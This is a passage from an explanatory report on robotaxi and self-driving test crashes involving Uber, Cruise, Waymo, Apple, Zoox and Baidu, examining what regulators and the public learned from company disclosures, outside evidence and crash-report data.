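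The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber and Volvo solved both compatibility problems after the crash.

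The main safeguard was therefore the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and did not look up until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It listed other contributing factors, including the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

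Uber's management had made this kind of failure more likely. In the autumn of 2017, the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the video. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. They fired nine and retrained the other nine. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

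The public knew little of this and could not have learned it from a list of Uber's crashes. In the 18 months before the death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with the software driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. A reader of that list would probably have concluded that other drivers were the danger. The warning signs were in Uber's software design, staffing decisions and disciplinary records. Operators also told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so people at Uber had seen the situation the software could not handle.

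After the crash, Uber gave the NTSB its sensor data, video and internal records, but investigators needed evidence from outside the company on one important point, what the operator was doing just before the crash. She told them that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it, and police obtained streaming records showing that her account had been playing a show throughout the drive.

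#### What changed after the Uber crash

Uber stopped all road testing the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. The software now retained an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

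The NTSB's recommendations to governments had less effect.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment before they test on public roads, and evaluate it | NHTSA left submission voluntary; since 2021 it has required crash reports |
| Arizona | Make developers apply with a plan for preventing crashes and operator inattention, and have experts review it | A 2021 law requires written statements from companies that run cars with no driver, but no expert review |
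| Uber | Finish setting up a formal system for managing safety | Uber began the work, which it expected to take four to five years, and sold the unit in 2020 |

Crash reports are a poor substitute for the self-assessments that the NTSB wanted, because they arrive after somebody has been exposed to the hazard. Self-assessments were voluntary, and by 2019 only 16 companies had given one to NHTSA, while 62 held California testing permits. The self-assessments varied widely in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. Uber released its own in November 2018, eight months after the death.

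Pennsylvania learned more from the crash than Arizona did. In July 2018 it began inviting companies to apply for a testing permit, and officials told the NTSB that Uber's testing in Tempe had significantly influenced their guidance. To test above 25 mph, a company needed either two people in the car or one with extra training. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. Pennsylvania asked each one for more documents or clearer answers before granting it. The state could therefore learn about a company's precautions before a crash, but only because its staff read the applications and asked questions.

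### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise tested under much stricter rules than Uber had faced in Arizona, and the public knew a good deal about its problems. Its cars had blocked San Francisco's fire crews, and NHTSA had investigated their hard braking. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and robotaxi services, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

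On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car then began to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. The robotaxi may not have been able to avoid hitting her, but its software caused the dragging.

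#### What Cruise showed and told regulators

Cruise met with regulators the next day. Its staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but connection problems kept some viewers from seeing that part. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first believed California regulators had seen the dragging on the video.

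| Audience | What it first received | How it got the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The October 3 meeting, then written reports that left out the dragging | Cruise's 30-day report mentioned the dragging |
| California DMV | The October 3 meeting, where the DMV says it saw only the events up to the car's first stop | Another government agency told it that the car had moved again; Cruise supplied the full video on October 13 |
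| Utilities commission | An account that left out the dragging | Cruise supplied the full video on October 19 |
| Journalists | A video that ended before the dragging | The DMV's announcement on October 24 |

The first written reports omitted the most serious part of the event, and Cruise gave journalists a shortened video. A bad connection doesn't explain either of these, though it could explain what viewers missed in a meeting.

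Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise published the firm's 195-page report in January 2024. The lawyers criticized poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both companies, but that the report described Cruise's internal discussions at length and none of General Motors'.

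News coverage made the report sound more favorable to Cruise than it was. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the law firm had found no intent to deceive. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) has a headline that is literally accurate but easy to misread. The lawyers said only that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" an intent to mislead, which leaves the question open. Luu, who read five news stories about the report, suspected that four of the writers had not read it.

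The finding looked weaker still ten months later, in November 2024, when Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid a trial if it met certain conditions.

#### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to correct how the software responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November.

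The fines came later and were small. Cruise offered to settle with the utilities commission in January 2024, and the commission approved a $112,500 penalty that June. In September NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports and required it to report its fleet size and mileage, which the agency does not ask of other companies under its general order. Together with the criminal fine, the penalties came to about $2.1 million, or about 0.02 percent of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise.

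#### Did concealment end the program?

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Concealment is an appealing explanation, because another driver caused the first collision and all three fines were for what Cruise had reported or left out. Cruise also lost its driverless business in San Francisco when it lost its permits, while Waymo kept expanding there.

But the DMV suspended the permits both because it found the cars unsafe for the public and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It learned of the dragging and of Cruise's omission at about the same time, so the date of the suspension does not show which mattered more. The DMV had already sought a smaller fleet because of Cruise's earlier incidents, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had given a prompt and complete account.

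General Motors also kept funding Cruise for 14 months after the crash and committed another $850 million in mid-2024. When it stopped, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Companies have closed such programs over costs without any scandal, as Ford and Volkswagen did in October 2022 with Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly backed.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. The fault was serious but repairable, and Cruise's concealment probably made the shutdown much longer. General Motors then decided that catching up would cost too much. If Cruise had told regulators everything on October 3, it might have returned to the road sooner, but it would still have needed billions of dollars from General Motors, which was losing patience.

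### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm (a folding sign on its side), because children may be about to cross the road. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

Waymo had a good reputation with regulators at the time. In 2025 NHTSA closed an earlier investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, partly because of Waymo's recalls and what Husch Blackwell, a law firm, describes as its transparent communication. Waymo also published data on its crashes and mileage. But the new problem could not have appeared in any of its crash data, because the cars hit nobody and the federal order covers only collisions.

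#### Who found the problem

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, near children who were getting off. A video alerted NHTSA to the incident. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on October 17 in response to a media report, although it had no crashes on file. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought this was probably not the only such incident.

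The Austin school district then supplied many more cases. Its buses have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so it could document violations without Waymo's help. By November 20 it had found 19. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six.

Waymo had also been investigating, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release deployed widely in mid-September. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the path.

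Waymo found the first known case through its field monitoring, also on September 22. In October its engineers noticed that violations had become more common and found the cause. On October 30 a Waymo safety committee ordered an urgent fix, and the company installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The recall report does not give the day the engineers found the cause, so it's unclear whether they found it before NHTSA opened its investigation.

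NHTSA's pressure may have affected the public record more than the repair. On November 24, after Waymo had installed the fix, Tanya Topka, who headed NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it planned to file a recall. In the same letter, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times when Austin's students were boarding and leaving buses, as the school district had requested. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, and the company filed it eight days later, covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing made the cause and timeline public.

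NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) also sought information that crash files do not contain. It demanded video of violations that Waymo did not have to report under the federal order, and details of any help from remote staff. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let the agency calculate a violation rate.

#### The violations after the fix

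Austin's school district said that five more violations took place after Waymo assured it of a software update. Some of those five may have happened while Waymo was still installing the update, but another car passed a bus on December 1, two weeks after Waymo had finished. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district as concluding that the update had not solved the problem. The district had counted about two dozen violations by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

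One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

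Even a software fix that worked perfectly could have allowed this violation. It happened at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo was evidently operating while students were boarding buses. The same video supports part of Waymo's defense, because five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car did. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The video isn't enough to test that claim, because it shows only one stop, and a fair comparison would need the number of buses that Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered.

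Talk1370 reports that the NTSB added a violation on March 25 to its investigation. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but a car can break the law without getting a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a company's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents came after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA refers to "a large number" of incidents, but the public does not know the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*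 (2026).

The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and the violation on March 25 came about 18 weeks after the repair. At a constant weekly rate, two-thirds of the violations would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would be consistent with a rate that had fallen by about half. Waymo's mileage was also growing, which would tend to raise the weekly count. Still, the continued violations show that the fix did not solve the whole problem.

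NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report will probably take 12 to 24 months from the start of its investigation in January 2026.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, as parents were dropping off students. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. A remote assistance worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

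This time NHTSA learned of the crash from Waymo, which told the agency the same day and filed its formal crash report on January 28, within the five-day limit, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation the day it received that report.

Waymo quickly published a defense, stressing that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" (quoted in School Bus Fleet). It said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is a good argument about reaction time, but Waymo appears to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph when the child appeared. A careful driver passing double-parked cars outside a school might already have slowed down.

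NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough before the child appeared and how it behaved after the impact. The NTSB is also investigating the crash and had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings.

### What regulators learned from companies and from others

| Case | From the company | From others |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | After the death: sensor data, video, design limits, training and disciplinary records | Police obtained the phone evidence; Volvo simulated its own braking system |
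| Cruise | The initial collision at once; the dragging late or incompletely | Another agency told the DMV that the car had moved again |
| Waymo, school buses | The cause, the software dates and the repair | A video exposed the problem; bus cameras documented repeat violations |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | The crash and the injury, on the same day | The NTSB began its own investigation |

Outsiders could often see that something had gone wrong, but they needed the company to explain why. Austin's cameras could show a car passing a bus, but not that the software had calculated that the car was in the way, or that a worker in Michigan had given a wrong answer. Regulators could get those facts only from Waymo's records, so a good public reporting system would not have replaced their power to demand documents.

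Companies' records also need an independent check. Cruise had the full video, but its regulators still received different versions of the event. The DMV discovered the discrepancy because it talked to another agency. If only one regulator had been involved, Cruise might have kept the dragging secret for longer, although the injured woman, the emergency crews or any witnesses could eventually have revealed it.

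Waymo reported the Santa Monica crash promptly, which compares well with Cruise's conduct, but this is weak evidence that Waymo would be equally frank about something worse. The child's injuries were minor, and a crash outside a school at drop-off time would have been hard to hide. Waymo also knew what had happened to Cruise.

The school bus case depended on luck, because Austin's buses already carried cameras. Most traffic violations aren't recorded this way. A robotaxi that cuts off a cyclist or fails to yield at a crosswalk may leave no record outside the company unless somebody happens to film it. California's new notices of noncompliance would capture only the cases an officer sees.

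## What the public learned about programs that kept quiet

Reporters and city officials watched Uber, Cruise and Waymo closely and helped expose some of the failures. Far fewer people watched Apple's test cars, or Zoox's before the company began carrying passengers. Baidu advertises how many rides it gives but releases little about its crashes. What outsiders know about the Apple, Zoox and Baidu programs depends mostly on what a government made each company report.

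### Apple

Apple never announced a car, but it needed a permit and had to file annual reports to test one on California's streets. It began driving converted Lexus SUVs around Cupertino in April 2017. Its first disengagement report came almost two years later, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019). The public also knew little about other permit holders. In early 2017, Korosec counted 21 companies with permits and only 11 that had filed reports, some just to say they had not tested on public roads.

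The figures that Apple eventually filed are hard to interpret. Fortune (2021) reports that Apple's cars drove almost 80,000 miles in 2018, with a disengagement about every mile. In 2019 they drove 7,544 miles, with one every 118 miles, and in 2020 they drove 18,805 miles, with one every 145. Apple cut its mileage by about 90 percent in 2019, so the hundredfold improvement that year may reflect easier roads or a change in which takeovers it counted, but the totals are not enough to determine the cause.

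Apple's test cars covered more than 450,000 miles in California between December 2022 and November 2023, over three times the previous year's distance, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Apple ramps up its autonomous driving efforts in California, US*. The article calls the testing "largely incident-free" based on public data. In earlier filings, Apple's most recent collision as of February 2021 was in 2019, according to *Apple Self-Driving Test Vehicles Doubled Mileage in 2020* (2021).

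Apple's record is weak evidence that its cars were safe. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about a one in six chance of driving 450,000 miles without such a crash. The cars also had a safety driver at the wheel.

The public learned from a Bloomberg report in early 2024 that Apple had given up on its car. California cancelled the testing permit more than six months later, on September 27 (MacRumors' *Apple Cancels Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Permit in California After Abandoning Car Project* (2024)). In the meantime, the state's register showed the program shrinking. Apple had once employed more than 200 test drivers, and by May it had 15, according to AppleInsider.

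The state filings show how far Apple's cars drove in California and how often people took over. They leave out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They also don't explain why the project failed. After about ten years, Apple's engineers presumably knew a lot about which approaches hadn't worked. Some may have taken that knowledge to other companies, but nobody can learn it from the mileage and disengagement figures.

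### Zoox before its exemption

Zoox attracted less attention than its larger rivals, but it left a longer public record than Apple. Claims Journal (2020) listed it with Waymo and Cruise among the leaders in California testing, and called the state's figures the only standardized public measure of the technology in the country. The federal reporting order added crash narratives to the public record in 2021. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from March 2026, in which a garbage truck in Austin hit a Zoox test car head-on while the car was slowing down.

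These reports led NHTSA to open an investigation in May 2024 into why Zoox's cars braked suddenly, after two motorcyclists were hurt running into the back of them. NHTSA obtained Zoox's data on hard braking and concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, according to its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). The federal order had not required Zoox to report one of the four, so the public files included only three. Zoox had installed a software fix on its cars by November 2024 but did not file the recall describing the fault until March 2025.

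Other faults caused no crashes. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped in front of an oncoming lane. Zoox searched its records and by early December had found 62 cases of its cars unnecessarily crossing a lane line near an intersection. The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles and sudden route changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which Zoox wrote, covers 332 vehicles and lists no collisions. The public learned about these crossings because Zoox decided they warranted a recall.

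### What the exemption added to the record

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and several federal vehicle standards were written for cars that have them. Zoox therefore needed special permission to use it, and NHTSA could attach conditions. In August 2025, the agency allowed Zoox to run a demonstration service without charging fares. The permission letter, NHTSA (2025), requires much more of Zoox than the general crash-reporting order does.

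| Zoox must report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Crashes, other risky contact and any injury | One business day |
| Traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, and stops of more than two minutes in a traffic lane when the car needs outside help | Five business days |
| Miles driven by each vehicle | Monthly |
| Unplanned help from remote staff, lost connections of more than 15 seconds, and very hard braking or acceleration | Monthly |

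Zoox must also keep video of the events in its monthly reports for at least four months. It could run no more than 50 of the vehicles at once until it had filed a month of reports and met with the agency.

NHTSA can therefore calculate a crash rate for these robotaxis. But the letter does not require anyone to publish the reports that Zoox must send to the agency. The public copy of the letter has passages blacked out, including the software version. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator* (2025) reported that it was unclear how many of the cars were on the road when NHTSA announced the permission.

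Some of the private reporting did reach the public. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, then braked hard and stopped. Nobody was hurt. Zoox told NHTSA five days later because its exemption required it to, and on July 16 it recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives this chronology and mentions no collision, so the general order alone would probably not have required Zoox to report the event. The reporting duty may not be the only reason for the recall, though. That July, NHTSA had also told self-driving companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Carrier Management (2026).

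To charge fares, Zoox needed a broader exemption, which it requested in August 2025. NHTSA asked for public comments in March 2026 and received 120. It put the application and Zoox's answers to its questions in a public docket, with the confidential parts removed (Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026)). The docket also includes Zoox's guide for emergency crews. The exemption took effect on July 31, 2026, for two years (NHTSA, 2026). It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year and requires Zoox to publish maps of where they operate.

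Two weeks later, as it began charging passengers in Las Vegas, Zoox published an account of how it decides that its cars are safe enough. The company adds up the risks from software, hardware and fleet operations to predict how many miles its cars will drive between harmful events. It must meet its target before it releases any change that affects safety. The document is detailed enough for engineers to criticize, but The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the document omits the fleet's current figure. Zoox also doesn't define how much safer than a human driver it aims to be, beyond "significantly".

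Outsiders still can't calculate a reliable crash rate for Zoox. The Next Web gives about three million autonomous miles and 123 collisions, which would be 41 per million miles, more than five times Waymo's unfiltered rate. But the collision count stops in March, and the mileage figure dates from August. The federal reports also include crashes of Zoox's converted Toyota test cars, and it's unclear whether the three million miles include those cars; if they don't, 41 is far too high.

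### Baidu and the Wuhan outage

Baidu's published totals are much larger. By October 2025, its Apollo Go service had driven 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) without a safety operator and completed more than 17 million rides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. There is no matching public count of crashes. If Apollo Go's cars had crashed as often as Waymo's did in the insurance institute's data (7.4 times per million miles, including minor bumps), they would have had about 640 crashes. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how well the cars drive from the few crashes that foreigners have heard about.

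The best-known failure became public because it blocked traffic across a large city. On the evening of March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Passengers inside the stalled cars filmed themselves trying to reach customer service. Police said the likely cause was a "system malfunction" but did not say how many cars had stopped, according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026). City News Service reached a customer service representative who claimed to know nothing about a general failure, and Baidu had issued no statement when the article appeared.

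News reports around the world said that 100 or more of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan. That figure came from a traffic officer in a video by a Shanghai news outlet, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Baidu reportedly had more than 500 cars in the city (Hart, 2026), so perhaps a fifth of the fleet stopped, or considerably more. By comparison, the public got an exact count of the stops after Waymo's cars stalled in the San Francisco power cut.

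Wang (2026) notes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that police reported no injuries, while videos online showed other vehicles rear-ending stalled robotaxis. Both can be true, but outsiders have no crash reports to check.

Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for Level 4 cars nationwide and telling local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled. Local officials should learn more about all three companies from the tighter reviews, but the public won't unless somebody publishes the results. The authorities may already have known much more about the outage than they announced.

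### Few known incidents and few incidents

A program may have few known incidents because it is safe, because it has driven very little, or because outsiders can't see what goes wrong. The table shows which of these explanations the public record can rule out.

| Program | Miles known, and source | Crashes known, and source | Can outsiders calculate a crash rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Over 450,000 in the year to November 2023; state reports | Few; state collision reports | Yes, but only for California tests with a safety driver |
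| Zoox | About 3 million by August 2026; the company | 123 by March 2026; federal reports | Not reliably, because the dates and perhaps the vehicles differ |
| Baidu | 87 million without a safety operator by October 2025; the company | No total; police notices, news and passengers' videos | No |

Apple has the shortest crash record and the smallest mileage, so its record mostly reflects how little it drove. The public cannot rule out a high crash rate for Baidu but has no good evidence of one.

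Deaths are harder to hide than minor collisions. Teoh and colleagues assumed that the federal files included every fatal Level 4 crash, because the news media would have noticed any that were missing. That assumption is reasonable for American robotaxis but weaker for China, where the state controls the press, although the Wuhan videos did circulate.

Crash reports are still useful without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crash that self-driving cars and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files federal reports. An AI model sorted the reports' narratives into the categories that federal statisticians use for human crashes. Among driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half that for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle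 crashes was also lower. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times one ran into them.

This method cannot show how often a company's cars crash, because a company whose cars crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix of crashes. Waymo also accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes, so the results are weak evidence about Zoox. Without Waymo, the rear-end figure is about 14 per 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45.

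Jang also found a problem with relying on companies' own descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car struck the other party. The AI model, using only the narratives, identified this in seven. Jang attributes the errors to how the companies framed events. Companies also left serious facts out of some narratives. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative didn't mention the deployment. Outsiders therefore need the coded fields to check the narratives, even when they can read them.

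### The case for keeping quiet

A company that avoids attention may behave more safely in some respects. It has no public launch date to meet and no need to demonstrate the car before it is ready. It also makes fewer boasts that could lead passengers or drivers to trust the car too much. Uber might not have hastily cut the number of operators per car if its program had been quieter, although nobody has shown that publicity caused that decision.

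Apple fits this argument best. It kept a driver in every test car, never sold rides or cars to the public, and had no promised launch to cancel when it gave up. A company that had spent years promising investors a robotaxi might have found it harder to stop. But Apple apparently stopped because the technology was too difficult, so it might have stopped even if it had publicized the program. Apple could also fund the work itself, while a small company may need publicity to raise money.

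Zoox is a less convincing example. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), its head of system design, Qi Hommes, said the company "started very small, with a small fleet". That was sensible, but Zoox had little choice, since NHTSA limited how many vehicles it could run and barred it from charging fares.

A company that gets little publicity can still make a doubtful safety claim. Zoox certified in 2022 that its robotaxi met federal standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification the next year, according to Claims Journal (2025). In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had designed the vehicle from the beginning to comply with every applicable standard. The public file omits the letter's attachments because Zoox claimed they were confidential. In 2025, NHTSA required Zoox to remove or cover all statements that the vehicles complied, as a condition of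 the demonstration exemption.

Keeping quiet helps a company by avoiding publicity, which it can do while still releasing its crash reports and mileage. In practice, though, it is hard to release this data without attracting any publicity. Apple's first mandatory report led to a headline saying it ranked worst, even though California warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Fear of such headlines could encourage a company to test on easier roads.

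Detailed reports to a regulator avoid much of that pressure, and a recall can later make the serious faults public. But the public then depends on the company and the regulator to decide which faults are serious, and may not get enough detail to judge for itself. Zoox's recall report on its lane crossings, for example, gives the number of crossings but not the miles driven, so readers can't tell how often the cars made the mistake.

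## Whether companies learn from each other's failures

Crash reports can help rival developers as well as regulators and the public. A company that learns how a competitor's car hurt somebody can check its own cars for the same fault before anyone else gets hurt. But publishing a report doesn't guarantee this, because the rival's engineers still have to act on it.

### From one company's crash to another's repair

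Six steps have to succeed before one company's failure makes another's cars safer. The table applies them to the October 2023 incident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the cause | Cruise's software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over | The company hides or misreads the evidence |
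| Somebody describes it in general terms | A car may move off after a collision while a person is still underneath | The description fits only one company's software |
| Another company receives the description | Safety engineers at Waymo or Zoox read it | It is confidential or late, or nobody has the job of reading it |
| That company tests its own system | Engineers simulate collisions that leave a person or object under the car | No rule requires the test |
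| It fixes any fault | The car stays still until the software or a remote worker has checked around it | The fix creates a new hazard, such as a car that blocks traffic after every bump |
| Somebody verifies the fix | A separate team repeats the tests and watches the fleet | The company checks only its own work |

A useful general description of a failure names the dangerous behavior and the conditions that produce it, and leaves out the code. This is hard to write because the description can easily be too specific or too broad. "The software misclassified the impact" helps Cruise's engineers, but another company's software may not classify impacts at all. "Be careful after a collision" applies to everyone but gives engineers no specific problem to look for.

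Engineers who have enough detail about a crash can test how a different system would have handled it. Volvo did this with its own emergency braking after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. But Volvo had built the car and was not Uber's rival, so it had good access to the details and a reason to help.

If each step in a chain of six succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only 26 percent of the time (0.8^6). Perfect disclosure would raise that to 33 percent if it ensured that other companies received every description but changed nothing else. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why more openness might make little difference to rivals' cars unless somebody also requires testing.

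In the United States, learning between companies most clearly fails at the testing step. When NHTSA finds a defect, it can make the company responsible recall its cars and can check the repair afterwards, as it is doing with Waymo and the school buses. The recall report is public and often explains the fault well, but it does not require other robotaxi companies to test whether their own cars would do the same thing.

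### Bauranov's argument that failures recur

In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Aleksandar Bauranov argues that American robotaxi companies keep repeating each other's mistakes because regulators treat every failure as one company's problem. The essay begins with the Cruise crash. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning. As it pulled over, it snagged the barrier, pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles. Bauranov writes that federal crash data since then show robotaxis continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He also lists passengers opening doors into traffic and Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses as repeated failures.

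In both crashes, the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the second crash. By mid-2024 Cruise had recalled its cars and published its lawyers' report, and Waymo's engineers almost certainly knew about both. They may never have tested their own cars for the same behavior, or they may have tested for a trapped person and not thought of a barrier, but outsiders can't tell which.

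The claim about the wider crash data is harder to assess, because Bauranov doesn't identify the cases or say how many he found. Companies report on the federal form what a car was doing before a crash, but what it did afterwards is likely to appear only in the narrative. Companies can leave it out, as Cruise did, so a search of the narratives could miss cases. It could also include cases where the car was right to move, since a driver should usually get out of the traffic lane after a minor bump.

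A fair test would separate cars that pulled over safely from cars that moved with somebody or something in the way. It would then compare how often each company's cars did the latter per collision, before and after October 2023. Bauranov doesn't report such a comparison, so his claim is plausible but unproven.

His other examples are weaker evidence about whether companies learn from each other. The school bus violations were repeats of Waymo's own mistake, and he doesn't say which companies' passengers opened doors into traffic.

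Hard braking is a stronger example, though Bauranov doesn't use it. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for hard braking, which led to a recall. In May 2024, the agency opened a similar investigation into Zoox. The two systems may have braked for different reasons, so Zoox might not have been able to copy Cruise's repair, but it could have tested its own cars for hard braking.

But a repeated failure doesn't prove that nobody learned. Waymo's cars drive about 3.9 million miles a week, so a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would recur about every two and a half weeks. If a repair removed 90 percent of the risk, the fault would still recur about twice a year. Bauranov's goal of "zero repeats" is therefore too strict for a growing fleet, and repeats per mile would be a better measure.

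He complains that Tesla redacts its incident summaries in the federal database, but since May 2026 it has done so only for crashes involving driver assistance in customers' cars.

### The Cornell interviews

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations for *My Precious Crash Data*, a study of why companies rarely share records of crashes and near misses. The team, most of it at Cornell University, held the interviews by video throughout 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half of the interviewees came from the traditional car industry and half from organizations that specialize in self-driving technology. They included engineers, managers and researchers who study how people behave around cars. Two team members then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

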